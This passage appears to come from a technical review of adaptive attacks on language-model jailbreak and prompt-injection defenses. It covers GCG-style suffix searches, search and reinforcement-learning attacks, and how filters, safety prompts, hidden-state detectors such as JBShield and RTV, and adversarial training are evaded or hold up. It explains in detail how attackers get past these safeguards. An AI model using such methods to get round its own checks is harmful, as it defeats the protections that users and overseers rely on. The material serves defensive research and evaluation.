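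The "black-box" attacker here can compute losses on the underlying model but has no access to the defense, and can't try a prompt on the defended system and adjust it. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot usually lacks the model's weights but can try a prompt, see the result and adjust. The black-box columns therefore don't measure robustness to ordinary attackers.

The black-box I²-GCG suffixes succeeded on all 50 requests against each undefended model. The perplexity filter doesn't alter the prompts it lets through, and Chen and colleagues switched off the models' randomness, so a prompt that passes gets the same response as it would without the filter. The filter's robustness score must therefore equal the share of prompts it blocked, which was 49 of 50 for Vicuna, 35 for Llama-2 and all 50 for Llama-3. The other 15 Llama-2 suffixes fell below the cut-off by chance, since the attack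 did not search for low perplexity.

The same reasoning applies to MAC, which also broke every request on the undefended Vicuna. The filter stopped only 12 of MAC's 50 prompts. The filter's measured robustness on this model is therefore 98% or 24% depending on which search tool made the suffixes, even though neither tool used any information about the filter.

The filter made no difference against ICA, whose prompts are readable text. The three models scored 66%, 100% and 86% both with and without it. But the filter raised Vicuna's score from 4% to 52% against AutoDAN, whose prompts are also readable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper about malicious instructions hidden in the data that an AI assistant reads, found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish and poorly against one that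 produces readable text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that optimized suffixes can now be fluent enough to match normal text in whole-prompt perplexity.

ICD, the self-reminder and PAT change the text around the suffix but block nothing. A search on the bare model tunes 20 tokens to work in one exact context, so it isn't surprising that many suffixes stop working when a defense adds refusals or instructions nearby. But this tests only the attacker's 50 suffixes, not whether another suffix of the same length would work with the added text in place. The white-box search nearly always found one that did.

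Even the black-box scores vary widely by attack. On Vicuna, the self-reminder refused 94% of requests under MAC and 26% under I-GCG. It refused 86% under I²-GCG, the strongest white-box attack, so I²-GCG is not the best choice for an evaluator who wants suffixes that transfer to an unknown defense.

### Earlier adaptive tests of the same defenses

White-box tests dating back to 2023 had found these defenses more robust. Wei and colleagues ran an adaptive version of GCG against ICD with two examples, and the attack succeeded on 75% of requests on Vicuna and 20% on Llama-2. Against the self-reminder, it succeeded on 85% on Vicuna and 36% on Llama-2. Measured robustness on Llama-2 was therefore 80% for ICD and 64% for the self-reminder, but Chen and colleagues later measured 0% for both.

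The better search probably accounts for much of the drop, given how far I-GCG and then I²-GCG improved on plain GCG on the same Llama-2 model. It may not account for all of it, because the two studies used different set-ups. Reading the 2023 figures as the worst case for Llama-2 would have been wrong by 80 points for ICD and 64 for the self-reminder.

To attack the perplexity filter, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) added a term to the GCG loss that rewards low perplexity (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*). With a weight of 0.1 on this term, the largest that left the attack effective, the prompts nearly always got past the plain filter.

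Jain and colleagues also tried a windowed filter, which computes perplexity over short stretches of the prompt so that a fluent request can't mask the high perplexity of a nonsense suffix. In the worked example above, the last ten tokens have a perplexity of 5,000, far above either cut-off. Only 20% of the low-perplexity attacks got past this version, an apparent robustness of 80%. That estimate comes from a 2023 search, though, and the ICD figures show how quickly such estimates can become outdated. Alon and Kamfonas report that the windowed filter also blocked about 7% of the harmless prompts in AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions.

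### What the judge counts as a break

All scores in the table come from the refusal-phrase judge. Chen and colleagues say this judge measures refusal and does not assess whether a response contains harmful instructions.

One of the randomized defenses in their own paper rewrites the prompt before the model sees it. In one example, it changed a request to hack into a corporate network into a request to log into one, and the model agreed to explain how to log in. A person would call that response harmless, but the phrase list would score it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

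A suffix can also change a request's meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that a few extra tokens telling the model not to answer turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and twenty free tokens leave plenty of room for such a change. The search target makes this less likely because it requires the model to begin by agreeing to the original request, but a model can agree in its first sentence and then write something useless.

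The judge's errors also don't average out over a long search. I²-GCG searches until the judge accepts the complete response. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of response, such as rambling text that neither refuses nor helps, a search that tries enough suffixes may well find one. The judge's error rate on ordinary responses would then understate its error rate on the responses where the attack stops.

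Direct evidence about how often this happens is limited. Wei and colleagues warned that refusal-phrase matching "may not be fully reliable" and added a second model as a judge, plus human checks. Jia and colleagues had people check the responses behind the 100% success of I-GCG, a closely related attack, on the undefended Llama-2. That makes it unlikely that most breaks of this type are empty. But a defensive prefix or a set of refusals in the prompt may push a model toward vaguer compliance than an undefended model would give.

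If one in ten of the responses counted as successful attacks were actually harmless, a score of 0% would mean that five of the 50 requests had survived this attack, for a true score of 10%. For the true score to reach even 50%, 25 of the 50 responses would have to be harmless. The judge can clearly recognize refusals, since it found 563 in the black-box runs. So the finding that the defenses collapse under a white-box search is fairly reliable, but the exact zeros are not. One person could settle the matter in about nine hours by reading the 600 responses from the twelve white-box tests, each at most 300 tokens long.

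### What 50 requests can establish

If the judge made no mistakes, a score of 0 of 50 means that worst-case robustness on those 50 requests is zero, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defense fails on a request. The score is weaker evidence about harmful requests in general.

If the attack fails on a share $r$ of all requests like these, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent draws is $(1-r)^{50}$. This chance drops to 5% when $r$ is about 5.8%, so 0 failures in 50 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 5.8% on the failure rate. For PAT on Llama-2, where the attack failed on one request, the limit is 9.1%.

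PAT's 2% is also no evidence that it is better than the other defenses. If two equally robust defenses are each tested on 50 requests and exactly one request survives in total, it is equally likely to be in either set. Chen and colleagues found similar noise when they ran the full attack on Llama-3 with the perplexity filter under three random seeds, measuring robustness of 2%, 0% and 0%.

Warm starts weaken the calculation further, because it assumes that the 50 tests are independent, while each search begins where the last one ended. If a suffix found for the seventh request also works on the eighth and ninth, those are hardly separate tests. There is no good estimate of how dependent the tests are. If the 50 requests carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the limit would rise from 5.8% to 11%. With the equivalent of 10, it would be 26%.

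None of this helps the defender on the 50 requests themselves, which stay broken however the attacker came by the suffixes.

All 600 runs used the same 50 requests, which Jia and colleagues had drawn at random from AdvBench's harmful behaviors, so testing more models and defenses didn't enlarge the sample. Chen and colleagues note that AdvBench consists mainly of short requests. These tests don't show whether a harmful request spread over a long conversation or buried in a document is easier or harder to defend against.

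### Three small models

Vicuna and Llama-2 date from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, and all three have 7 or 8 billion parameters. White-box search needs a model's probabilities for particular tokens and many thousands of runs per request, so small open models are the natural choice. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, only in their work on certificates.

Under I²-GCG, the three models also had no robustness without a defense, so any robustness had to come from the defense alone. A safety prompt might add more robustness to a model that already resists some suffixes, or it might add none and only make the attack take more steps. The twelve scores don't show which would happen, and they give little basis for guessing how the same attack would do against the much stronger models that companies were selling by late 2026.

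### The claim got narrower

An earlier version of the paper claimed more broadly that the improved attack made most typical deterministic defenses "exhibit nearly 0% worst-case robustness". It also argued that the evaluation would be sufficient if it ran long enough, because the optimization was guaranteed to converge.

In the current version of their paper, Chen and colleagues claim only that most of the "tested deterministic defense configurations" have near-0% empirical robustness under their adaptive white-box evaluation. They limit this result to the defenses, models, attacks and prompts in their experiments, and add that it doesn't show the defenses are useless in practice.

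The newer wording, "empirical" instead of "worst-case", fits the evidence better. A measured score of zero proves that worst-case robustness is zero only if the judge never mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, and checking for a list of refusal phrases doesn't guarantee that.

The description of the attack also changed. The earlier version credited the drop mainly to token consistency and called the attack a slight improvement on I-GCG. In the current version, tests that remove one part of the attack at a time show that leaving the defense out of the loss weakens the attack as much as removing token consistency does. The earlier version also reported that warm starts brought the success rate to 100% in about 100 steps, but the 100-step attack reached 88% in the later test on Llama-3.

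Many deterministic defenses fall outside the narrower claim. The twelve pairs include no windowed perplexity filter, no checker that reads the response before it is sent, and no model retrained to withstand attacks like these.

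## Do other deterministic defenses fare better?

Most other deterministic defenses also failed once attackers adapted to them, though a few recent ones have held against most of the attacks tried so far. The largest set of results comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defenses in 2025 and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

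These attackers could write as much text as they liked, not just a 20-token suffix, so their successes don't refute a claim about short suffixes. Most of them also couldn't see the model's weights, so an attacker with access to the weights might have succeeded where they failed.

Many of the defenses target prompt injection, in which the user is honest and a third party plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instructions.

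Nasr and colleagues relied mainly on two automated attacks. In the search attack, one language model writes candidate texts, the evaluator runs each one against the defended system, and a second model scores the result from 1 to 10. The best candidates and their scores go back to the first model, for up to 800 tries. This attack uses the system's observed behavior but not its internals. The other attack uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights toward outputs that earn a reward. The attacking model is given the method section of the defense's paper, and its reward rises with the probability the target assigns to the attacker's desired answer. This attack needs the target's probabilities but not its weights.

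### Safety prompts

Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues found that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses. Their search attack on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 99% of the time against Spotlighting and 95% against Prompt Sandwiching.

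The 1% figure overstates how well the prompts worked, because it comes from using Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks succeeded 30% of the time with no defense and 28% with Spotlighting, so the prompt gave little protection even against attacks that weren't adapted to it.

Robust prompt optimization (RPO) defends against jailbreaks by adding defensive text to every prompt. Like PAT, it uses a gradient-guided search to find text that makes the model refuse a set of known attacks. Its designers reported near-zero attack success on Llama-2. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates against RPO of 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with GCG, a white-box attack.

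Results in *MixAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, also give no sign that RPO helped. The paper tested RPO's published prompt on Llama-3-8B with 40 HarmBench requests. GCG succeeded on 60% of them with RPO and 47.5% without it. At least one of seven attacks succeeded on 100% of the requests with RPO and 90% without it. These differences are only four or five requests each.

### Training on known attacks

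Other defenses change the model itself. Circuit Breakers fine-tunes a model to divert the internal representations behind harmful text before they produce an answer. The reinforcement-learning attack, which used the model's probabilities, succeeded against it on 100% of HarmBench requests. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, cite another 100% success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models. That attack edited the embeddings directly, which requires access to the weights and doesn't produce text that anyone could type, so it is weaker evidence about robustness to prompts.

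StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to distinguish the user's instructions from the data it is working on. For StruQ, Nasr and colleagues used its designers' own test, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase. Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case. They also noticed that the attacker had learned to repeat the phrase many times. This made the model more likely to echo it, which raised the score without showing much about the defense.

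Meta SecAlign reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search attack reached 96% without access to the weights. Training did make successful attacks harder to find, which worst-case robustness does not measure. The median successful attack took 37 tries on Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 on Llama-3.3-70B, the model it started from.

### Filters

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that classify text as safe or unsafe: three small open models (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) and Google's proprietary Model Armor. The open models were trained on mixtures of ordinary prompts and known attacks. The search attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every try, which an outsider often wouldn't get, but it had no access to weights or gradients.

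The table shows how often the search attack succeeded on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. The Protect AI row leaves out some attack goals that the filter made impossible.

| Defense | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
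| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard did best on Gemini but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent could finish, so some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much. The texts that got through often looked like routine office instructions, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter couldn't catch them without blocking many more harmless messages.

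The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, are less one-sided. Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut attack success by more than 25 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break these systems too, but did not show this. Their search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs.

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails, the text has probably hijacked it. Its designers trained the detector against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues gave the target model one task, such as judging sentiment, while the attacker tried to switch it to another, such as spotting spam. The reinforcement-learning attack, whose reward partly depended on how well the detector repeated its key, evaded detection in every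 case, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The successful attack redefined the task, which left nothing obvious to detect. The conditional attack on MELON, described earlier, also avoided detection, by keeping its malicious instructions inactive while the defense checked for them.

These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test where they could. The 100% for Circuit Breakers refers to harmful answers, the 100% for StruQ to a printed phrase, and the 96% for Meta SecAlign to an agent's actions. Results also depend on the underlying model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the prompt cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with paraphrasing and 50% without it, though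 that result comes from a provisional rule-based judge.

### JBShield

JBShield examines a model's hidden states instead of the prompt's text. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer produces for a token. If harmful and harmless prompts produce consistently different hidden states, the difference between them gives a direction that tracks harmfulness. JBShield calculates one such direction for "toxic" content and another for signs of a jailbreak, each at a single layer. It then measures how closely a new prompt's hidden states align with each direction.

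JBShield flags a prompt only if its scores on the toxic and jailbreak directions both pass their cut-offs. A plain harmful request should score high only on the toxic direction, and the model can refuse it because of its safety training. A jailbreak should score high on both. The designers reported 0% attack success on Llama-3-8B, even against GCG-style attacks that targeted the two scores. Derya and Sunar found no detailed description or public code for those attacks, so they built their own.

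Derya and Sunar use a white-box attack with up to 600 steps per request. The attacker knows the model's weights and JBShield's directions and cut-offs. They tried several search objectives on 100 HarmBench requests. The table's last column counts successes out of all 100 requests, while Derya and Sunar report the success rate among requests for which the search produced a candidate suffix.

| What the search tried to reduce | Candidates found | Toxic score flagged | Jailbreak score flagged | Reported success rate | Successes per 100 requests |
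|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal signal | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6.1% | 6 |
| Both JBShield scores | 98 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 14.2% | 14 |
| The toxic score only | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 47 |
| The refusal signal and the toxic score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53.4% | 47 |

JBShield still caught nearly all the prompts when the attack suppressed the refusal signal. Lowering the toxic and jailbreak scores together also worked poorly, because changes that reduced one tended to raise the other. But JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are triggered, so the attacker needed to lower only one. Every prompt from the final attack, JB-GCG, triggered the jailbreak score, but none triggered the toxic score, so JBShield caught none of them.

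Across five choices of layers and test requests, JB-GCG's success rate averaged 46.2% and peaked at 53.4%, or about 43% and 47% when counted over all the requests. The full attack therefore broke no more requests than the simpler one that targeted only the toxic score. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples still left reported success between 43.6% and 64.1%. A second part of JBShield, which edits the model's hidden states when it detects either concept, lowered the peak from 53.4% to 30.7%.

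JBShield's reported zero was badly wrong, but its measured robustness under the best of these attacks is still 53%, far above the near-zero robustness of the defenses in the I²-GCG tests. The attack may explain part of the difference, because JB-GCG stops as soon as a prompt evades the detector and the model doesn't refuse. All 88 candidates in the strongest setting evaded JBShield, but 41 of them produced responses that the final judge didn't consider harmful. Continuing the search on those requests might have produced harmful responses to some of them.

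### RTV, the replacement

Derya and Sunar then designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), a detector meant to avoid JBShield's weakness. It measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts. It does this at three layers for each of the last five tokens, producing a "fingerprint" of 15 numbers.

Harmless and harmful prompts have fingerprints on opposite sides of zero. JB-GCG's prompts fall close to zero at layer 18, where the attack does its work, then drift toward the harmful side by layer 32. RTV looks for fingerprints that fit neither normal group. If $f$ is a prompt's fingerprint and a group has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its Mahalanobis distance from that group is

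$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}.$$

This is a distance in standard deviations that accounts for how the readings move together. If two readings have a correlation of 0.9 in normal prompts, a prompt two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. A prompt two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other has a distance of about 8.9, even though each reading is just as unusual on its own. An attacker who adjusts one layer without controlling the others may produce that kind of mismatch.

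RTV calculates a prompt's distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a cut-off. It lets ordinary harmful requests through for the model to refuse. Calibration needs no examples of jailbreaks. RTV caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts with a cut-off meant to flag 5% of normal prompts, and 81% of them with a cut-off meant to flag 1%.

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its directions, statistics and cut-off. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as JB-GCG had taken against JBShield. They argue that the attacker's two goals, suppressing refusal and evading detection, conflict because suppressing refusal moves the hidden state away from where a harmless prompt would put it. On these numbers, RTV is the strongest counterexample so far to the pattern that deterministic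 defenses fail under white-box attack, but only its designers have tested it, and only on Llama-3-8B.

The 7% is hard to trust because the attack's loss put almost no weight on evading RTV. Its detector term is about $0.1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the harmless group. JB-GCG's prompts had a median distance of 7.1 to the nearer group, and at that distance the term is at most about 0.002. The refusal term, which sums readings from two layers, can range from −2 to 2. As printed, the detector term also shrinks as the prompt moves away from the harmless group, so minimizing the loss would push prompts away from that group, which is the wrong direction. This may be a misprint, since signs elsewhere in the paper also don't match their descriptions. The code could settle this, but Derya and Sunar plan to release it only after peer review.

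They tried five weights for the detector term on 20 requests and chose the smallest because it worked best, as one would expect if the term didn't help. The result may therefore resemble the earlier test in which the perplexity filter looked robust only because the search ignored it.

RTV also misses some ordinary jailbreaks. It flagged 72% of prompts from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request in natural language. JBShield flagged 97% and 77%, but it uses a separate calibration for each type of attack and assumes the defender knows which type is coming. These figures don't measure how many of the missed prompts would have produced harmful answers.

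*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports a similar result for SALO, another detector that reads refusal signals inside the model. A white-box version of GCG evaded SALO on about 16% of a set of AdvBench requests and produced harmful answers on 7%. That attack put heavy weight on evasion, and some of the prompts that evaded SALO had lost their meaning. For example, a request about manipulating markets had turned into a nonsensical question about a programming tool. The search against RTV put too little weight on evading the detector and the search against SALO may have put too much, so neither 7% figure is a good estimate of what a well-balanced attack would achieve. Other researchers have evaded some detectors that monitor a model's internal states.

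### Training against fresh attacks

Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of trained defenses on their use of fixed or weak attacks. In image classification, the training that produced lasting robustness generated new attacks against the model as it learned. This is adversarial training, which looks for model weights $\theta$ that do well against the worst input the attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x')\right].$$

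Here $N(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker can make from request $x$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is high when the model complies. For a language model, the inner maximum takes the most compute, because finding a good attack in text requires running the model many times.

R2D2 generates GCG suffixes during training, which takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) makes small changes to the embeddings instead of searching over text. This takes much less compute but trains the model on inputs nobody could type. *MixAT* combines text and embedding attacks by persuasively rewording a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded text. A version that takes more compute adds some GCG suffixes.

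The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request is worth 2.5 points. The "any attack" column uses the request-by-request pooling described earlier, counting a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks worked. The last column is the share of requests the model answered out of 250 harmless ones chosen to catch models that refuse too much.

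| Model | GCG success | Persuasive rewording success | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped GCG, the attack it trained on, and resisted several others, cutting PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 7.5%. But persuasive rewording still worked on most requests, and human-written jailbreaks worked on 45%. MixAT did much better across attacks, and the version with GCG suffixes left more than 90% of requests unbroken. However, that model also refused over 40% of harmless requests, which matters because a model can block every attack by refusing everything. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of requests broken by at least one attack from 90% to 25%, but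 the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 98% to 40%.

Generating the attacks during training roughly halved the "any attack" rate on Llama-3-8B. The rate was 52.5% when the training attacks all came from the original model instead.

These models have no separate defense component, so GCG attacks the whole defended system, but it may still miss attacks that would succeed. In the same tests, GCG succeeded on 27.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B with PAT's published prompt. I²-GCG later succeeded on every request against PAT on that model, though with different requests and a more lenient judge. GCG's success rate against MixAT on Llama-3-8B was 22.5%, only slightly lower than against PAT, so I²-GCG might also succeed far more often against MixAT.

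*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to reduce how much usefulness models lose under continuous adversarial training (CAT). Its version of CAT scored nearly twice as high as the original on a general helpfulness test for Vicuna and Mistral, and it lost at most 4 points of robustness in most attack scenarios. In one set of its results, GCG still succeeded on between 12% and 30% of requests.

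### Adversarial training against prompt injection

The strongest recent result from attacks generated during training is *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026; not the I²-GCG group), which defends against prompt injection. For each of about 19,000 training examples, an attacking model gets 240 tries to write an injection that works on the current version of the defended model, which then trains on the best one. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end data-center chips.

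They also changed the training objective. Meta SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one answer over another without straying too far from a reference model. Let $g$ be the log-probability the model gives to the answer the user wanted, minus the log-probability of the answer the attacker wanted, when the input contains an injection. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gap for the reference model. The loss is

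$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g - g_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1 in these experiments.

In DPO, the reference is the undefended model reading the injected input, and it often prefers the attacker's answer. The gap is the log-probability of the user's answer minus that of the attacker's. If the reference has a gap of −50, a half-trained model with no preference (a gap of 0) has a loss of only 0.007, so training barely widens its gap further. SecPO measures the reference on the same input with the injection removed, where it prefers the user's answer. If the reference's gap is then +50, the half-trained model has a loss of 5.0 and training keeps widening its gap. In an actual run, the average log-probability of the attacker's answer fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO.

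Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the models with attacks that the training hadn't used, including a version of Nasr and colleagues' search attack that allowed up to 800 tries. On Llama-3.1-8B, that attack succeeded 89.1% of the time against a model trained with Meta SecAlign's method. Adversarial training lowered the rate to 29.2%, and the new objective lowered it to 12.3%. Scores on six tests of general ability barely changed.

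They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the attacks saved from the Llama run. The search attack succeeded on 78.8% of the AgentDojo scenarios with Meta SecAlign's training and on 8.8% with theirs (7 of 80, 95% interval 3.6% to 17.2%). Successful attacks also cost more to find with their training, averaging $34.90 each compared with $5.92. The attacks that still worked tended to present the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task.

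These search attacks didn't use the model's weights. In a white-box test on Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time, and an attack that imitates the markers separating trusted from untrusted text succeeded 10.6% of the time. Measured robustness was substantial, at about 89% against the stronger attack.

Prompt injection may be easier to defend against than jailbreaks, though. The system labels the untrusted text, so the model can learn to ignore every instruction in it. In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, and the model has to refuse some of the user's instructions while following others. Chen, Peng and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their claim.

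They also leave white-box attackers out of their threat model, arguing in part that a perplexity filter can easily catch the unreadable text GCG produces. But in the I²-GCG tests, an attacker who included such a filter in the search got past it on all three models. Chen, Peng and colleagues' white-box test used GCG, which dates from 2023, and they don't report trying I²-GCG or any of its other stronger successors.

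## Why do most deterministic defenses fall to nearly zero?

The simplest explanation for the near-zero scores is that most deterministic defenses make a harmful answer less likely but not impossible, and because the system stays fixed, an attacker can raise that likelihood again in small steps. This explanation combines several claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### A target that stays still

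I²-GCG keeps the best of 512 candidates at each step. When the defense is deterministic and the model's own randomness is off, a candidate gets the same score every time, so even a tiny improvement is real and the search can build on it. If each step lowers the loss by 0.03 on average, the search can bring it from 10 to 1 in 300 steps. Because the system also stays the same between requests, progress on one request can give the search a warm start on another.

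The main evidence is that the attack that broke nearly everything else failed on 62% to 88% of requests when Chen and colleagues tried it on defenses that alter the input at random. But random changes also damage the adversarial suffix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a defense that changes from one run to the next.

Determinism alone doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, because the attacker's search can still get stuck. When Chen and colleagues put the gradient shortlist back into their attack on Llama-3 with the perplexity filter, three runs that differed only in their random seed broke 42%, 82% and 4% of the requests, with the search in the last run getting stuck on almost every request.

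### A safety prompt adds a finite hurdle

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, write the probability of token $i$ as proportional to $\exp(b^\top h_i)$, where $b$ is the vector that the model computes from the prompt and $h_i$ is a fixed vector for the token. A safety prompt changes $b$, which can make a token extremely improbable but not impossible, because an exponential is always positive.

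Suppose a safety prompt makes the attacker's target opening 10,000 times less likely for every suffix. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it rises by $\ln(10{,}000) \approx 9.2$. A suffix that gave the opening a probability of 0.36 (a loss of 1.0) now gives it 0.000036 (a loss of 10.2) and stops working. The defense would look successful to an evaluator who tested only old suffixes. But the loss rises equally for every suffix, so their ranking is unchanged, and a new search can take the same steps as before and then continue. If each step lowers the loss by 0.03, making up the extra 9.2 takes about 300 more steps.

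Real safety prompts won't shift every suffix equally. It's also possible that no 20-token suffix can lower the loss far enough, in which case a longer search wouldn't help. The arithmetic can't rule that out, but this seems to be rare, since I²-GCG found a working suffix in 449 of 450 cases across the three small models and the three defenses that add text to the prompt (ICD, the self-reminder and PAT).

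Other attacks give similar results. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeed with prompting defenses and those that succeed without them. People in their red-teaming competition found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Some designers now acknowledge this weakness when they present a defense. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defense that rewrites the user's prompt according to a rule, and explicitly does not claim robustness to an attacker who knows the rule and optimizes against it. Its experiments used fixed attacks.

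### A filter is another model to fool

A perplexity filter is a language model with a cut-off, and most other filters are neural networks trained to classify text. A white-box attacker can search for a suffix that exploits weaknesses in both the filter and the main model.

An attacker who must fool both the model and a filter still has an enormous number of possible suffixes to choose from. Suppose one suffix in a trillion breaks the model, one in a trillion gets past the filter, and the two properties are independent. Then one in $10^{24}$ does both. Llama-3's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, so about $10^{78}$ would still work. The filter makes working suffixes rarer and the search longer, but it would have to be far stricter to eliminate them.

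This argument depends on the assumption of independence. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which has little to do with whether the model will comply, so a search can find a suffix that both passes the filter and gets the model to comply. Detectors such as RTV use the model's own refusal signal, so the two requirements may conflict, and far fewer suffixes, or none, could meet both. The results are loosely consistent with this, since JBShield held up better than the perplexity filter. But the attacks differed in strength, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the detectors.

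### Training covers the attacks it has seen

Training a model on known attacks can fail to protect it against other kinds. R2D2, for example, stopped the GCG suffixes it was trained on but not persuasive rewording.

This explanation has the best controlled evidence of the four. In the SecPO experiments, replacing fixed injections with freshly generated ones cut the search attack's success rate by about two-thirds, with the same model and objective.

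Training against strong attacks takes too much compute, because the attacks go out of date as the model learns from them and have to be regenerated. Running I²-GCG's 100-step version just once for each example in SecPO's training set would take about 145 days on one data-center chip. Developers therefore train against attacks that are weaker or take less compute, so a stronger attack may still succeed at test time. The same pattern occurred in image-classifier research.

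### Must a breaking prompt exist?

These explanations do not rule out a better defense of the same kind that no input can break. Several theorems suggest that no such defense is possible, although each applies to a narrower setting than its headline claim.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two text sources, one well-behaved and one badly behaved:

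$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. Safety training may make it tiny. As the model reads a prompt $s$, the weights shift toward the source that would more probably have written it:

$$\frac{\text{weight of bad source}}{\text{weight of good source}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

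An attacker can therefore write text that is typical of the bad source and unusual for the good one. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence sampled from the bad source raises the logarithm of this ratio by more than $\beta$ on average. After $n$ sentences, the gain is more than $\beta n$, so the bad source takes over once $\beta n$ exceeds about $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Their main theorem guarantees a prompt of

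$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's average behavior score is within $\epsilon$ of the bad source's level, or worse. The scores run from −1 to 1.

Reducing $\alpha$ helps the defender little because the length of the attacker's prompt grows only with $\ln(1/\alpha)$. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, these ranges give prompts of two to seven sentences, even though $\alpha$ is below one in ten million. The table shows the effect of reducing $\alpha$ further.

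| Further cut in the bad source's weight | Added to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ | Extra sentences if $\beta = 5$ | Extra sentences if $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10,000-fold | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 100-million-fold | 18.4 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

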